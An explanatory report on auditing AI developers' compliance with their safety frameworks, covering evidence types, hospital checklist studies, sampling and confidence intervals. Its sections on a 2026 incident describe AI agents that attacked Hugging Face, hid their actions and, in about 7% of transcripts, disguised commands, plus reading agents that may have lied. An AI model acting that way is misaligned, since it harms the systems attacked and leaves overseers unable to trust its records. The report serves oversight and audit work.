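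The government, which can issue subpoenas, has learned somewhat more. OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, it refused to give detailed information about all of the incidents and handed over mostly public material and redacted messages. The complaint also cites OpenAI's statement that it learned of the July loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. If that is right, OpenAI's staff had missed the incident, so even full access to their records from those days might not have revealed it.

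## Gathering evidence of routine engineering decisions inside a company

Public documents contain little about the decisions engineers make between launches, such as giving an unreleased model to more colleagues. The company has plenty of records of these decisions, because engineers change permissions, run tests and merge code with software that logs their actions. An investigator with access still has to work out which records to trust. One hospital reported 100% compliance with its surgical safety checklist, but a researcher who audited 142 operations there found none in which the team had completed it.

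Suppose a developer's framework requires the safety team to test a new model version for dangerous capabilities and approve the results before more than 100 colleagues can use it. A decision occasion then arises each time staff expand access to a version beyond 100 colleagues, and the investigator needs to know whether the tests and approval came first.

### Four kinds of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might use into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. They discuss the benefits and limits of each in general terms, and the application to this rule is only an illustration.

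Structural information describes how a company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with senior executives and statements signed by managers. For this rule, it could prove that a safety team exists and has the authority to refuse access. It is easy to collect and exposes few secrets, but it can't show whether anyone used that authority in a particular week. It is also the easiest kind to stage, since a company can appoint a head of model access and never send that person a request.

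Procedural information covers how the company carries out its policies, through written procedures, internal reports, approval emails and request tickets. A ticket can prove that a named person approved a particular expansion. But tickets don't record a company's culture or unwritten norms, so a reviewer could read hundreds of approvals without learning that everyone regards them as automatic. Staff can stage this evidence by filling in a ticket afterwards. Homewood and colleagues also warn that people who expect their messages to be read may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace.

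Exception requests are especially useful procedural records, because anyone who asks to skip a test has acknowledged that the rule applies. A year without any requests is harder to interpret, since staff may have followed the rule every time or may have started skipping tests without asking.

Operational information shows how people do the work day to day. Reviewers get it by interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings, reading message threads, and doing walkthroughs, in which they follow one piece of work from start to finish. It can show why a team skipped a test and whether the team knew the rule applied. Gathering it takes a lot of staff time, so a reviewer can usually cover only a few cases. A company can also stage a walkthrough by choosing a release that went well.

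Technical information comes from the models and the systems they run on. An access log records when each account received permission, and the evaluation system records when a test started and finished. These records are good evidence of what happened and in what order, but they rarely show why, and a log of a finished test doesn't prove that anyone read the result. They are harder to stage, but a team could still run the test with settings too weak to find anything, or on a different version from the one its colleagues received. The reviewer should therefore match the version number in the test record to the one in the access log. Homewood and colleagues rate nearly all of this material as highly confidential, and add that auditors may lack the expertise and computing power to run their own tests.

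The kinds of information are most useful in combination. The records of one expansion might look like this:

| Record | Kind | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | Procedural | In force since January | Tests and approval must come before wider access |
| Code review | Procedural | Monday 16:10 | A colleague approves a change that adds 400 accounts |
| Access log | Technical | Monday 16:25 | The 400 accounts receive access |
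| Chat thread | Operational | Monday 17:02 | An engineer writes that the tests should finish overnight |
| Evaluation system | Technical | Tuesday 03:40 | The tests finish |
| Approval ticket | Procedural | Tuesday 10:15 | The safety team approves the expansion |

A reviewer who saw only the procedure and the ticket would conclude that staff had followed the rule. But the access log shows that 400 people could use the model eleven hours before the tests finished, and the chat thread shows that at least one engineer knew the tests were still running. This order of events is convincing because nobody created the log or the thread to satisfy a reviewer.

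Homewood and colleagues suggest three levels of ambition for a company planning a review. The minimalist version uses only structural information, the next adds procedural information and staff interviews, and the comprehensive version uses all four kinds. In this example, only the comprehensive review would be sure to include the access log. A less ambitious review could find the breach only if an interviewee mentioned it or a reviewer happened to compare the ticket with the code review. Such a review might be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would be a poor way to measure the gap between rules and practice.

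### A control that exists and a control that works

Financial auditors test a control's design separately from its operation. According to Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for the US accountancy exam, auditors test design and implementation by asking whether the control could prevent or detect an error and whether the company has put it in place. They test operation by asking whether the right person or system carried out the control as designed, as often as required, throughout the period.

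In the example, the control's design and its operation can both fail. If the access system lets any engineer add 400 accounts without approval, the design is weak, and another breach is likely even if everyone means well. If the system requires approval but a manager regularly uses an emergency override, the design may be sound while the control fails in operation. The first problem calls for a change to the software, while the second requires someone to find out why the manager keeps using the override.

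The study guide also states that asking people about a control is not enough to test whether it operates. Auditors get stronger evidence by inspecting records, observing the work, analysing exceptions, or carrying out the control again themselves (reperformance). An honest safety manager may say that every expansion comes to her for approval, because she never sees the ones that don't. To reperform the approval in the example, a reviewer could take the test results the safety team had at the time and check whether they supported its decision.

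Strong controls can also reduce a reviewer's work. *AS 2201* is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting. Under it, an auditor with enough evidence to rate the risk of a control failing as low can ordinarily do less of the other audit work. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer. If the developer's software blocks any expansion of access until it finds an approved test result, and the reviewer has confirmed that nobody can bypass this check without leaving a record, the reviewer can examine fewer expansions by hand.

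### What hospital records leave out

No study seems to have compared an AI developer's compliance records with what its engineers did, but researchers have compared records with practice in hospitals. Since 2008 the World Health Organization has promoted a surgical safety checklist, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Hospitals record whether the team used the checklist, and observers can watch operations to see whether it did.

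Levy, Senter, Hawkins and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, did this at a children's hospital over seven weeks. *Effectiveness and meaningful use of paediatric surgical safety checklists*, a review of such studies by Lagoo, Lopushinsky and colleagues (2017), gives the main figures. The compliance rate for the same operations varies greatly depending on how compliance is defined.

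| What counts as compliance | Rate |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own report | 100% |
| The team held the pause before the incision | 97% |
| Share of the 13 items done, on average | About 31% (4 of 13) |
| The team completed the whole checklist | 0% |

Only 4 of the 142 teams completed more than half of the checklist items. Teams usually confirmed the patient's identity and the procedure, but often didn't discuss whether the instruments were sterile, how much blood loss to expect, or whether anyone had concerns. Staff surveyed blamed confusion about who was responsible for what and why the checklist existed. The hospital's figure may have been honest, since nearly every team did stop for the pause. If an AI developer reports that it reviewed every release, a tester should ask what it counted as a review.

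Electronic records can still differ from what people did. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared electronic checklist records with video and sound recordings of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital, where a nurse ticks off the 28 items on a computer screen. The records showed that teams completed 89% of the items on average, but the recordings showed 47%. The final stage of the checklist was recorded as done in 93% of the operations, but teams carried it out in only 80%. The records also didn't include the time of each item, so nobody could tell from them whether a check came before or after the step it was meant to protect.

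Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse's silent check didn't count. This is fair when the rule requires the team to speak, but it means the recordings don't prove that staff neglected half of the checks. In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, an interview study, several hospital staff did say that people marked incomplete checklists as complete.

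Records can also understate what people do. Lagoo and colleagues describe a study of 48 operations in which observers heard the opening check in 95% of cases but found it documented in only 79%. For the check before the incision, the two figures were nearly equal, at 69% and 71%. The hospital studies therefore don't provide a standard correction for a company's records, so a tester has to measure the error in that company by checking some of its records against better evidence.

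The hospital evidence applies best to records that people fill in manually, such as approval tickets and review forms. It applies less well to access logs, because software creates the entry when a permission changes, whether or not the engineer remembers the rule. Some electronic records also depend on manual entry, as the Danish ones did, so their accuracy depended on what the nurse ticked.

The studies also give some reason to think that practice can be measured accurately. In *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014), trained observers followed 873 operations while a hospital ran safety workshops, redesigned its checklist and introduced report cards. Levy also worked on this study. The share of items completed rose from 30% to 96%, and the share of operations in which the team completed every item rose from 0% to 61%. Staff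 had already been using the checklist at what the researchers called acceptable rates, so measuring only whether they used it would have shown little improvement.

### When people know someone is watching

People may behave better when they know that someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Lagoo and colleagues warn that it may inflate compliance in open audits. The Danish staff had all consented to the recording, so even 47% may be higher than their usual rate. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to improve their performance when they expect an audit. They count this as a benefit, and for safety it is, but a measurement taken during an audit may be a poor guide to practice during the rest of the year.

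The simplest way to measure ordinary practice is to use records from before the company announced the review, since nobody can go back and run a missed test on time. The reviewer should ask the company to preserve these records before telling staff about the review. Suppose engineers ran the required tests for 12 of 20 expansions in the months leading up to the announcement, and for all 10 afterwards, each time before the expansion began. The earlier figure of 60% is the better estimate of ordinary practice, and the later one shows that the engineers can comply.

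Another remedy is to record everything and review part of it later. Lagoo and colleagues describe a children's radiology service that filmed all its procedures and reviewed 13% of the checklist recordings over three years. Staff knew about the cameras but would have grown used to them in that time. Compliance did improve steadily, because the reviewers gave the teams feedback and the teams changed how they worked. Technology companies already log much of their engineering work, so an AI developer could adopt this method more cheaply than a hospital can.

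Airlines take a third approach, called a Line Operations Safety Audit. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and note the problems that arise, the crew's errors and how the crew deals with them. The airline promises not to discipline pilots for anything the observers see, and the observers leave names out of their notes. Pilots may still fly more carefully when observed, but they have less reason to hide how they normally fly. A flight can also end safely after several errors, and its routine paperwork may never mention them.

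An AI developer could place an observer with a release team on similar terms, but its promise would offer less protection. It could agree not to punish its engineers, but it couldn't stop California's Attorney General from using the observer's notes against the company. Homewood and colleagues write that evidence that a company knew about a potential harm and didn't respond properly may help establish negligence in court. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody take such notes.

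Interviews can be distorted in a similar way. Staff may hold back because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Homewood and colleagues also cite an experiment in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared a reward, and suggest that a model launch or a rising company valuation could have the same effect. But employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. Private interviews can therefore help the reviewer find leads and learn about unwritten rules, and the reviewer can check what people say against the logs.

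### Who could do the work

A developer's own audit team can most easily gather evidence of routine engineering decisions. Its members already have access, know the systems, and can look at decisions throughout the year without creating a new security risk. But they work for the company they are judging, so outsiders have little reason to rely on a favourable result.

Outside reviewers usually depend on the company for their fees, but they also have reputations to protect. Homewood and colleagues compare several types of firm and find that none has all the necessary skills. They rate the four largest accounting firms highly for experience with compliance reviews and for handling confidential information, but say that these firms know little about the most capable AI systems. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know AI deeply but have no record of reviewing compliance. Law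 firms are skilled at interviewing and can often offer legal privilege, which protects sensitive findings from disclosure. Privilege may encourage people to be frank, but it can also keep the findings from the public. A joint team could cover most of the gaps, but it would cost more, and there is some risk that nobody would take responsibility for the conclusion.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company save money by doing an internal review first and fixing any problems before the outside reviewers arrive. This is sensible for a company that wants to comply, but it would distort the measurement if the outside reviewers looked only at the period after the fixes. They should also examine the earlier months and ask for the internal findings.

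Companies have good reason to limit access. Homewood and colleagues report that an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a security compliance review and later exploited it to reach sensitive banking data held by Capital One. A developer can reduce the risk by having reviewers read documents on site, tracking which files they open, and giving each reviewer only the access they need. A reviewer checking the rule in the example needs to see account permissions, version numbers and times, but not the model's weights.

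*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding system. Auditors would check developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information", including governance records, training processes, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves.

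| Level | Basis of the audit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides; mainly covers a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider view of company risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
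| AAL-4 | Strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 relied partly on information from OpenAI. METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. The answers were useful evidence, but they came from the company under evaluation, and a financial auditor would class them as inquiry.

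Measuring routine decisions probably requires at least AAL-2, because AAL-1 concentrates on a system's properties rather than on how people behaved. The absence of AAL-4 is less serious here, because a tester can learn a lot about ordinary carelessness and deadline pressure without being able to catch a company forging its logs. The tester should state that the result assumes the logs are genuine.

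Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For instance, a finding that the access system blocks unapproved expansions should lapse if the company replaces that system.

Few compliance reviews have been completed. Homewood and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning them. As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have published an independent review of whether its staff followed its whole safety framework.

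### What METR could learn at OpenAI

The deepest recent example of outside access is an incident investigation rather than a compliance review. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access.

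The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times, but they could not search its infrastructure themselves or run the main model involved. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated at the top of the report that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

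This access was enough to reconstruct how the agents communicated, why they joined the attack and how they tried to hide their actions. METR did not try to judge whether OpenAI's staff had followed the company's safety rules, and the access would not have allowed it to. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen that report in advance, and checking its claims was outside the scope.

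On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report. A compliance reviewer who accepts releases chosen by the company may also get an incomplete sample, since a search for the word "approval" will miss releases that nobody approved.

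METR then tested how complete its evidence was. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent action that had produced each one, and estimated that its evidence covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A reviewer of internal releases can similarly start from the access log and look for the approval matching each release, because starting from the approvals would miss every release that never had one.

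METR also disclosed a conflict of interest that payment rules don't remove. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and said that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, and there is no sign that they were wrong. But a reviewer whose access depends on the company's goodwill has more reason to be gentle, even if unpaid, than an auditor with a legal right of access.

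### Breaches that nobody is looking for

California's SB 53 does not assign anyone to routinely examine a developer's internal decisions. Critics object that the state can punish companies for breaking their frameworks but has no systematic way of detecting when one does. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step but conclude that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating developers. Until it does, the state is likely to learn of a routine breach only if an incident exposes it, the company admits it or an employee reports it.

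The act covers few employees, but it protects them quite strongly against retaliation for reporting routine breaches, because they need only reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken its framework. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports that reach the state.

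The engineer most likely to notice that 400 accounts received access too early may work on infrastructure and so not be covered. Even a covered employee can't rely on the act when speaking to a journalist or a hired reviewer, because it doesn't list either as a recipient. A company that wants an honest review should therefore tell staff in writing that their confidentiality agreements allow them to answer the reviewer's questions.

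A whistleblower can direct an investigator to a breach that would have taken months to find, but can't show how often such breaches happen. Three reports of skipped tests could come from a company that made ten expansions or one that made a thousand. People also report what shocks them, so a shortcut that everyone has come to accept may produce no reports. The investigator should use a report to decide where to look, then examine other decisions of the same type.

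### When AI agents do the work

AI agents now write much of the code at the leading developers, and they can start tests, review changes and alter permissions. They often leave a fuller record than a human engineer. METR's transcripts contained the agents' commands and the reasoning they wrote before acting. To learn why an engineer skipped a test, an investigator has to ask, and the engineer may give an answer that makes the decision look better than it was.

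An agent's transcript isn't always accurate. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no agent succeed in altering a transcript afterwards, though it could not rule this out. A reviewer should therefore compare the transcript with a log from the system that carried out the command, preferably one the agent has no permission to change.

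Many of the transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so METR had to give most of the reading to agents running on an OpenAI model. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading, and METR could not rule out that the reading agents had lied. A compliance reviewer who relies on AI to read the logs should check a random sample by hand and, where possible, use a model from a different developer.

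It is also less clear whom the rule binds. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to get the new version to the research teams by Friday, and the agent adds 400 accounts without waiting for the tests. The engineer never decided to skip the tests, and the agent is not an employee who has agreed to follow the framework. The tester should still count a breach when calculating the compliance rate, because the framework binds the company and the agent expanded access before the tests were finished. It is harder to name a responsible person. The best candidate is probably whoever gave the agent permission to change access, because that person could have made the tests a condition.

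The tester should collect some records that a study of human engineers wouldn't need: the instruction the agent received, the permissions it had, and whether anyone had shown it the rule. Standing instructions are particularly valuable because they can record rules that human colleagues might only have passed on in conversation. For example, a team's instruction file might tell agents to skip slow tests for minor updates.

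O'Donnell's idea of an institution fits AI agents poorly because it covers people who expect to keep dealing with one another. An agent may run for an hour and never work with the same colleagues again. Replacing engineers with agents also leaves fewer people who can report a breach. If five engineers once handled an expansion and one now supervises agents that do it, four fewer people could notice that the tests came late.

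## Sampling decisions and calculating how often the rules are followed

An investigator can find out whether staff followed a rule on one occasion by comparing logs, test records and approvals. To find out how often they follow it, the investigator needs a list of every occasion when the rule applied, and must decide how many to check and how to combine the results. Auditors have detailed guidance on most of this, but it was written for payments and computer systems, and nobody seems to have applied it to an AI developer's safety framework.

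This section uses an invented example throughout. In one quarter, a developer's staff make 1,200 decisions, each covered by one of three written rules.

| Kind of decision | What the rule requires | Occasions | Checked | Compliant | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of internal access to a model | Tests and approval first | 60 | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Security exception | Written approval first | 300 | 100 | 92 | 92% |
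| Safeguard change | A test before the change goes live | 840 | 100 | 78 | 78% |

A security exception lets someone temporarily work outside a normal security rule. A safeguard change alters a protection such as the filter that blocks dangerous requests. The reviewer examines every expansion and randomly selects 100 decisions of each of the other kinds.

### Combining the results

The reviewer checked 260 decisions and found 221 compliant, or 85.0%. This pooled figure is a poor estimate of compliance for the quarter because the reviewer checked every expansion but only about one in eight safeguard changes. Safeguard changes have the lowest compliance rate, and they make up 70% of the decisions but only 38% of the checks.

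A better method is to estimate the number of compliant decisions of each kind and then add those:

51 + (0.92 × 300) + (0.78 × 840) = 982.2

Dividing by 1,200 gives 81.9%. Auditors estimate errors in accounts the same way. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, an auditor who has sorted items into groups projects the errors in each group separately and then adds the results.

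Sorting decisions into groups takes some knowledge of how the company works. The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, published by the US Congress's audit office (GAO) for reviews of government computer systems, lets auditors treat changes to several systems as one population only if the approval process is consistent across them. Otherwise, auditors sample and evaluate each system separately. If the team that maintains the developer's biological weapons filter has its own release process, auditors should sample that team's changes separately.

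### The margin of error

The reviewer found 78 of 100 safeguard changes compliant, but another random 100 would probably have given a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples.

The textbook formula works badly when a sample is small or nearly every decision is compliant. If 99 of 100 changes were compliant, the interval would extend above 100%, and if all 100 were, it would have no width at all. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the Wilson interval instead:

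limits = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the rate in the sample, *n* is the number of decisions checked, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.78 and *n* = 100, the midpoint is 0.77 and the margin is 0.08 on either side, so the interval runs from about 69% to 85%. This interval is slightly too wide, because the formula assumes a very large population and the reviewer has checked 100 of the 840 changes.

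The overall 81.9% needs its own interval because it combines a full count with two samples that have different weights. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the Wilson method to such cases. Here it gives an interval of about 76% to 87%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the safeguard changes. If the reviewer had checked 160 safeguard changes and only 40 exceptions, the overall margin would have been about 4.5 points instead of 5.5 for the same amount of work, but the rate for exceptions would have been much less certain.

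The less often staff break a rule, the narrower the confidence interval needs to be. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, stress defining the margin of error relative to the proportion. A margin of two percentage points is useful when staff break a rule 22% of the time, but almost worthless when they break it 1% of the time.

### How many decisions to check

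Auditors usually want to know whether a control works well enough to rely on, which takes fewer checks than estimating how often it fails. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2025) has a table for this kind of test. An auditor who finds no more than the permitted number of breaches can conclude with 90% confidence that staff break the rule no more than 5% of the time.

| Decisions checked | Breaches permitted |
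|---|---|
| 45 | 0 |
| 78 | 1 |
| 105 | 2 |
| 132 | 3 |
| 158 | 4 |

To test whether an agency has obeyed a law, GAO's auditors may check as few as 32 transactions if the agency's own controls seem effective, and 58 if they don't. These sample sizes assume a population of more than 5,000 items, so they are a little larger than a developer with 840 items would need.

With 22 breaches in 100, the invented developer far exceeds this test's limit. A financial auditor could stop checking once the breaches passed that limit, but a reviewer estimating a rate has to finish the sample. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, the reviewer would need to check roughly 200 of the 840 safeguard changes. When the population is large, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many checks.

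For controls that operate less often, the manual on computer systems suggests very small selections, such as two of four quarterly reviews or five to nine of 52 weekly ones. These are enough for an auditor, who has other evidence to support the conclusion, but they are almost useless for calculating a rate. In an example from NIST, an inspector finds four defective items among 20, and the 90% confidence interval for the true defect rate runs from 7% to 40%.

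The reviewer should fix the sample size before starting. Suppose the reviewer checks 45 decisions, finds one breach, and then checks 33 more to try to pass under the table's next row. If staff break the rule 5% of the time, this second chance raises the probability of a pass from 10% to about 14%. GAO tells auditors not to use its tables for a sample they have enlarged this way.

Some of the chosen decisions will be impossible to check. Suppose the company had deleted the test logs for four of the 22 safeguard changes that the reviewer marked as breaches. Auditors following GAO or PCAOB guidance would ordinarily count those four as breaches if they could find no other evidence. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by losing records. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a reviewer might instead report that compliance can't be determined. The reviewer can do both by giving 78% as the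 main result and adding that it would be 82% if staff had tested all four changes in time. If staff cancelled a change before it went live, the rule never applied to it, so the reviewer should replace it with another randomly chosen change.

### Complete records and late tests

For each safeguard change in the sample, the reviewer checked whether the change record was complete and whether the logs showed that the test had run before the change went live. The records were complete for 97 changes, but the test had run in time for only 78. The gap between paperwork and practice was therefore 19 percentage points.

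At least 19 changes therefore had a complete record and a late or missing test. If the sample is typical, the same is true of about 160 of the quarter's 840 safeguard changes. A reviewer who relied on the records would have reported 97% compliance for safeguard changes, the kind of decision with the worst result.

The two figures should be published together, because the remedy depends on whether they match. If both were 78%, the company would know from its own records that staff were skipping tests. Because the records show 97%, its managers may believe that the rule is working. The discrepancy may have a harmless explanation, such as a form that staff can complete as soon as a test is scheduled, and the reviewer should look for one before suspecting anyone of falsifying records. Neither figure shows whether a test result ever changed a decision, which needs separate evidence.

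### Decisions that left no record

All these calculations start from a list of 1,200 decisions, and compiling it is the hardest part of the work. If an engineer changes a safeguard without opening a change record, no sample of the change records, however large, can include that decision.

Auditors solve the same problem in company accounts by sampling from a source where the omitted items would appear. To find sales that a company never recorded, the PCAOB suggests starting from the shipping documents. An AI developer's technical logs can serve the same purpose.

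| Kind of decision | Technical source | Sign of an unlisted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of access | Daily copies of each model version's permissions, and the log of accounts that used it | More people have access than any approved request allows, or an account without recorded permission uses the model |
| Security exception | Comparison of actual security settings with the approved ones | A setting differs and no exception covers it, or the exception has expired |
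| Safeguard change | A digital fingerprint of the safeguard's code and settings each day | The fingerprint changes and no change record exists |

The reviewer can also use copies of the permissions to find gradual expansions. If a rule applies once more than 100 people can use a model, a team could pass that threshold by adding 30 people a week for four weeks, without anyone making a decision that looked like an expansion. The reviewer has to calculate the running total and count the day it passes 100 as an occasion when the rule applied.

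If the company supplies the list, the reviewer should see the query that produced it. GAO tells auditors to verify the settings used to extract data. A query for changes labelled "safeguard" would miss one that an engineer labelled "performance", and a query limited to the usual release system would miss emergency fixes made through another tool. A copy of a model on an unregistered server may not appear in any log. GAO's auditors compare inventories of equipment and software with other listings, and check whether the organisation can detect unauthorised components. The reviewer could similarly compare the list of servers that are supposed to run models with records of which machines are using large amounts of computing power.

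Comparing two incomplete lists can also help estimate how many expansions are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose the copies of permissions contain 54 expansions, the usage logs contain 48, and 42 appear in both. Together they contain the 60 expansions in the example. The permissions include 42 of the 48 expansions in the usage logs, or 87.5%. If they include the same share of all expansions, the true total is 54 ÷ 0.875, or about 62, so about two are missing from both lists. The estimate assumes that an expansion missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. This assumption is doubtful here because someone who copies a model to an unregistered server may keep the expansion off both lists, so the true number is probably higher.

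Failures to act are even harder to find, because they may leave no record. If a policy requires staff to retest every model after six months and they forget one, there is no event to log. The reviewer has to list every model in use, calculate when each retest was due, and look for the result.

Decisions missing from the list can matter more than sampling error. Suppose a later search of the logs uncovered 100 more safeguard changes, none recorded or tested. The estimated number of compliant decisions would stay at 982, but the total would rise to 1,300, and the compliance rate would fall from 81.9% to 75.6%. That is just below the earlier interval of 76% to 87%, which accounted only for sampling error in the original list. Checking all 1,200 decisions on that list would not have revealed the missing changes.

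### Sixty cases without a lapse

Suppose the reviewer had instead checked 60 safeguard changes at random and found no lapses. Staff could still have broken the rule nearly 5% of the time, which would mean that around 40 of the 840 changes went live untested. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding 60 compliant changes in a row would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%, which is unlikely but possible.

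The rule of three is a shortcut that gives the same answer. When a random sample of *n* cases contains no lapses, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the lapse rate is approximately 3 ÷ *n*. For 60 cases this is 5%, and for 300 cases it is 1%. The PCAOB gives almost the same example, in which finding no breaches in 60 items may be enough to conclude that the true rate is no more than 5%, but finding two or more may not be.

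The rule of three applies to samples, so a reviewer who checks all 60 expansions in a quarter and finds no lapses needs no confidence interval for that quarter. Uncertainty returns if the company uses that result to predict its future conduct. At 60 expansions a quarter, the company would need 15 months of perfect compliance to support a claim that lapses occur less than 1% of the time, even assuming that nothing about the company changed.

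A rate of 1% may be tolerable for routine updates, but not for decisions where one lapse could do great harm. Suppose that five of the 840 safeguard changes switched a safeguard off completely for a model with dangerous capabilities. A random sample of 100 would miss all five about 53% of the time. PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting the risk of sampling, and to sample only from the rest. The reviewer should check all five and draw the sample from the remaining 835. The same reasoning supports checking all 60 expansions. The reviewer should identify high-stakes decisions from what staff knew at the time, such as the model's risk rating, because choosing the ones that later went wrong would make compliance look worse than it was.

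Software can reduce the need for sampling. GAO notes that automated tools allow an auditor to test every item in a population. A simple program could check all 840 changes, comparing the time each test finished with the time the change went live. People could then review a sample of the changes for harder questions, such as whether the test covered the part of the safeguard that had changed. They would still need to check some of the program's results by hand, because a mistake in how it reads the times would affect all of them.

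### When two reviewers disagree

Even the question of whether a test came before a change can require judgement. An engineer may have tested a slightly earlier version, or released the change to a few users before the test finished. The reviewer should therefore have a second person judge the same cases independently. The Comparative Constitutions Project, from which Gutmann and colleagues took their data on constitutional texts, takes the same precaution. Suppose two coders judge the 100 safeguard changes like this:

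| | Coder B: compliant | Coder B: not compliant |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: compliant** | 70 | 8 |
| **Coder A: not compliant** | 8 | 14 |

They agree on 84 cases. But both coders call most changes compliant, so they would often agree even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, adjusts for this. Each coder says "compliant" 78% of the time, so two people guessing at those rates would agree on a share of 0.78² + 0.22², or about 65.7%. Kappa is the improvement over that figure as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

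kappa = (0.84 − 0.657) ÷ (1 − 0.657) ≈ 0.53

The coders achieved just over half of the possible improvement over chance agreement. Many researchers would call that moderate agreement and rewrite the instructions before coding anything else.

Both coders would report a compliance rate of 78%, even though they agreed on only 14 of the 30 cases in which at least one of them found a breach. Depending on how a third person resolved the other 16 cases, the final rate could be anywhere from 70% to 86%. That range is about as wide as the sample's confidence interval, and checking more changes under the same instructions wouldn't narrow it.

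Kappa can also mislead. If the coders agreed that 92 of 100 changes were compliant, and each found four breaches that the other judged compliant, they would agree 92% of the time, but kappa would be slightly below zero because they never agreed on a breach. It is safer to publish all four numbers from the table, along with the disputed cases and how they were resolved.

### Severity and the single figure

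Every decision counts equally toward the 81.9%. Suppose eight of the nine expansions that broke the rule were approved an hour late, while the ninth gave 2,000 people an untested model with dangerous capabilities. If staff had followed the rule for the ninth, the overall rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

One response is to give the more serious kinds of decision more weight. The result then depends on who chooses the weights.

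| Weight of each expansion, exception and safeguard change | Weighted compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1 | 81.9% |
| 10, 3 and 1 | 85.2% |
| 1, 1 and 10 | 78.5% |

Each of these is defensible. An untested expansion may expose a dangerous model to hundreds of people, and a faulty safeguard may affect millions of customers. Researchers who use weights should publish them before seeing the results, and should also publish the unweighted rate. Even then, a weighted average can't show that a particular breach was alarming, because enough good conduct elsewhere can offset it. A short description of every severe breach, next to the rates, would be more useful.

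The cause of a breach matters as well as its possible consequences. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether a departure from a control was an error or an irregularity, and whether it came from carelessness or from misunderstanding the instructions. An irregularity ordinarily calls for wider inquiry than an error. If an engineer deliberately changed the recorded time of a test, the reviewer would have to doubt other records from the same team, even though this adds only one breach to the count.

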